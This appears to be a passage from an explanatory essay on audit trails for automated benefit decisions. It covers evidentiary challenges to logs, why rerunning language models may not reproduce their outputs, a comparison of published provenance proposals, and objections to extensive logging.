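| 13 May, 08:51 | HB-117 opens the F-31 notice | Mail server |
| 18 May, 10:15 | Claimant disputes the decision: "I moved in on 2 May. That income isn't mine" | Call handler |
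| 21 May, 10:05 | Database administrator reads these entries and changes nothing | Access log |
| 9 June, 15:40 | Correction: the income belonged to the previous tenant. Earlier entries unchanged | Supervisor |
| 15 June, 10:20 | Export of 48,211 lines to the investigator, hash 9f3c71ae… | Log server |

### Four challenges to the record

If the officer told a tribunal, "I never saw the warning," the record would support the claim. The line about the tenancy was out of view, the case system logged no scrolling, and the officer opened the supplier's notice a day too late. The service manager opened the notice on 4 May and forwarded it a week later, and so could not plausibly make the same claim.

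If the line had been at the top of the page, the record would show that it was in front of the officer for 101 seconds. No field could prove that the officer read it, because the officer might have been on the phone, or might have stopped noticing a line that appeared on every tenth claim. The officer might also have learned of the fault without reading the line, for example from a colleague.

The claimant's lawyer might suggest that the entry was changed and that the officer typed the reason after the claimant complained. An expert would recompute the hash chain and compare it with the hash that the outside authority received at 15:00 on 12 May. If they match, the reason existed in its present form by then, six days before the complaint. Someone could still have altered it in the 51 minutes before the deposit, but the access log shows no privileged access in that time, and no one yet had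 a reason to interfere.

The stored version number, inputs and output show what the system did on 12 May, so an agency should not be able to end an inquiry by saying that the model has since been updated. Rerunning the system would help to explain why it made the mistake, but that is possible only if the supplier has kept version 4.2, which the agency should have required in the contract.

An allegation that an entry is missing is the hardest to answer. One check is to log the start of every assessment as well as its result, and to require exactly one result for each start. If the log for 12 May contains 50,000 starts, 49,986 scores and 13 errors, one start has no result. Each result names the start it belongs to, so an investigator can find out which claim has no result. AILEX's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026) proposes this method and calls it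 a "mathematical guarantee" that nobody has logged selectively.

Matching totals don't prove that the log is complete. An operator can leave out both the start and the result of a decision and the totals will still match, and AILEX warns that someone could insert false errors to make them balance. The agency should therefore also compare its log with records that other organisations hold. If the bank received 212 instructions to stop a payment that day and the log contains 211, the agency has a decision to look for, even if the log's own totals match.

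### Why rerunning a model may not reproduce its output

A conventional scoring program should give 62 per cent again if an investigator runs the same version on the same inputs. If the agency had used a language model, the investigator might get a different answer even with the same version and inputs.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes the model always choose the likeliest word, it often gives different answers to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 of them gave Feynman's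 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. The answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

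The variation can affect the decision as well as the wording. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that others have found it in the final answers that programs extract from a model's text. Moving the test to another provider can add to the variation, since *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same openly available model can perform differently across providers.

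Thinking Machines also built a fix that keeps the order of addition the same regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test, the software with the fix took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. An agency that runs its own model could accept that delay for decisions about people's homes, but one that rents a model can only ask its provider to use the fix.

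Without the fix, one failed replay is weak evidence that someone has falsified a log. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models repeated their answers to identical inputs between 50 and 96 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent, a single rerun of an honest log will fail to match in one case out of 25. At 50 per cent, it will fail half the time, so one failure is almost no evidence of falsification. Even then, ten independent reruns of an honest log would all fail only once in 1,024 cases.

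*LLM Output Drift* (2025) argues that financial institutions must be able to reproduce AI decisions months or years later. In the tests that Ren and colleagues cite, small models that were almost perfectly repeatable were right only 20 to 42 per cent of the time. Choosing a less accurate model to make audits easier would be bad for claimants. It is better to keep the original output and use replays to learn how the system tends to behave.

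A replay also has to hold the original data constant. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an AI agent against live data that have since changed is a different test from rerunning it against stored responses. If the benefits system looked up the claimant's address today, it would find the corrected tenancy and might well not raise a flag.

The organisation of the stored files matters too. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested whether an AI auditor could reconstruct 44 decisions by a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were linked and sorted by stage, the auditor could replay all 44. Without that organisation, it found 43 per cent of the evidence it needed in the same files and could replay none. The replays reran the checks around the model but reused its saved recommendation, so they avoided the problem of the model giving different answers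 each time.

### How published proposals compare

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, contributors from 13 countries set out ten principles for managing AI agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should log inputs, outputs, tool calls and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and operators should protect the log and make it tamper-evident. An agency that replaced its officer with an agent should add the rejected plans to the model record. But the guidance is about what the agent did, and its list does not include what a human reviewer saw.

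*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers the people in charge better. Its log treats managers' approvals, and waivers of normal controls, as separate events, each with a named person, a reason and any conditions. It can also log each export. The core fields for every event include the time, the actor, the model and the hashes, with an open field for details. There is no separate field for what a person saw, so whether it is recorded depends on whoever fills in the details.

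*Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. This revision, from March, expired in September. Yamakawa, its editor, works for AILEX, whose legal software served as a model for the design. The common fields record the actor, input, context, action, outcome and latest approval, and link each event to the one it responds to. A lawyer's approval, edit or rejection is a separate event.

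The February version, published under AILEX's name, also includes a useful way to reconcile deleting personal data with keeping evidence. The operator first keeps the full text, then deletes it but leaves an independent custodian with a key that can recover it from encrypted backups, and finally destroys the key. The hashes remain throughout. A lawsuit or investigation freezes the process at its current stage.

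AILEX's measures of human review are less convincing. They flag an approval as "rapid" if it comes less than ten seconds after the AI's output. But if software rejects claims overnight and a doctor signs 50 of them in a minute the next morning, every approval comes hours after the output and none is flagged. The count should start when the reviewer opens the case. AILEX also rates a system as "ideal" if people have reviewed 100 per cent of its outputs. Cigna's denials would have scored 100 per cent if every signature counted as a review. The draft does concede that no technical mechanism can guarantee a thorough review, and that users might wait before clicking to avoid the flag.

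*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a companion draft, says, as Zhao does, that an unaltered log can still be incomplete. It also lists tamper-evident storage among the EU AI Act's logging requirements, though Article 12 doesn't mention it. Kamimura belongs to VeritasChain, which promotes the framework, so such claims are worth checking against the law itself.

None of these proposals gives the affected person's objection as much prominence as the model record does. Research on AI agents has a similar bias. Ren and colleagues ranked ten kinds of record by how often studies of trading agents kept them. The agent's reasoning and stated confidence came first, and human intervention came eighth.

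### Objections to keeping this much

Cost is the easiest objection to check. If each decision takes up 20 KB and the agency makes 50,000 a day, the log grows by 1 GB a day, or about 3.7 TB over ten years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Adding a 200 KB screenshot to each decision would multiply the total by 11. Old models could take more room than the records without screenshots. Keeping every version of a 100 GB model that is updated monthly would add 1.2 TB a year. The larger expense is people's time, because somebody has to connect the systems, check the log and answer requests for copies. Even so, an agency that can afford to run 50,000 automated checks a day can probably afford to record them.

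The worry that logging will be for show is harder to answer. An agency could fill in every field and never read the entries. Regular tests by an outside auditor and second reviews of a random sample would expose this. If managers never change anything as a result, the log is still useful to a claimant but has not made the system safer.

Firms may also avoid keeping records that opponents could use against them, since the US rule on lost electronic evidence does not penalise a party for information it never recorded. But a good record also protects its owner. In the benefits case, it clears the officer and proves that the supplier did not report the fault until 4 May, which would help the agency recover its losses if the supplier had known earlier. That will persuade a firm that expects to be in the right. Firms with more to hide will probably keep such records only if the law requires it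 or courts hold the gaps against them.

Staff have good grounds to object to surveillance. The model record shows that one officer did not scroll down a page on a Tuesday afternoon, and a manager could use the same data to rank officers by speed. Ojewale and colleagues say that audit logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to the logs should be logged. The agency could open the detailed entries only for a dispute or a random check, and agree with staff not to use them in appraisals. It could also put the tenancy warning at the top of the page and require the officer to answer it before stopping the payment. The agency would then have no need to track scrolling, and the officer would be more likely to read the warning.

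The most serious objection is that a detailed log makes it easy to blame the most junior person involved. The log records the officer's 101 seconds on this claim, while the people who bought the system, set its threshold and decided how many claims each officer should handle may have left only a few emails. Horizon's records had the same imbalance between subpostmasters and Fujitsu's engineers. The model record therefore begins in March, with the head of service's approval, and includes the week when the manager did not pass on the warning. It should also include the officer's workload. If the agency had assigned the officer 200 claims that day, a seven-hour shift would have allowed about two minutes for each, and 101 seconds would look like the pace the agency had set.
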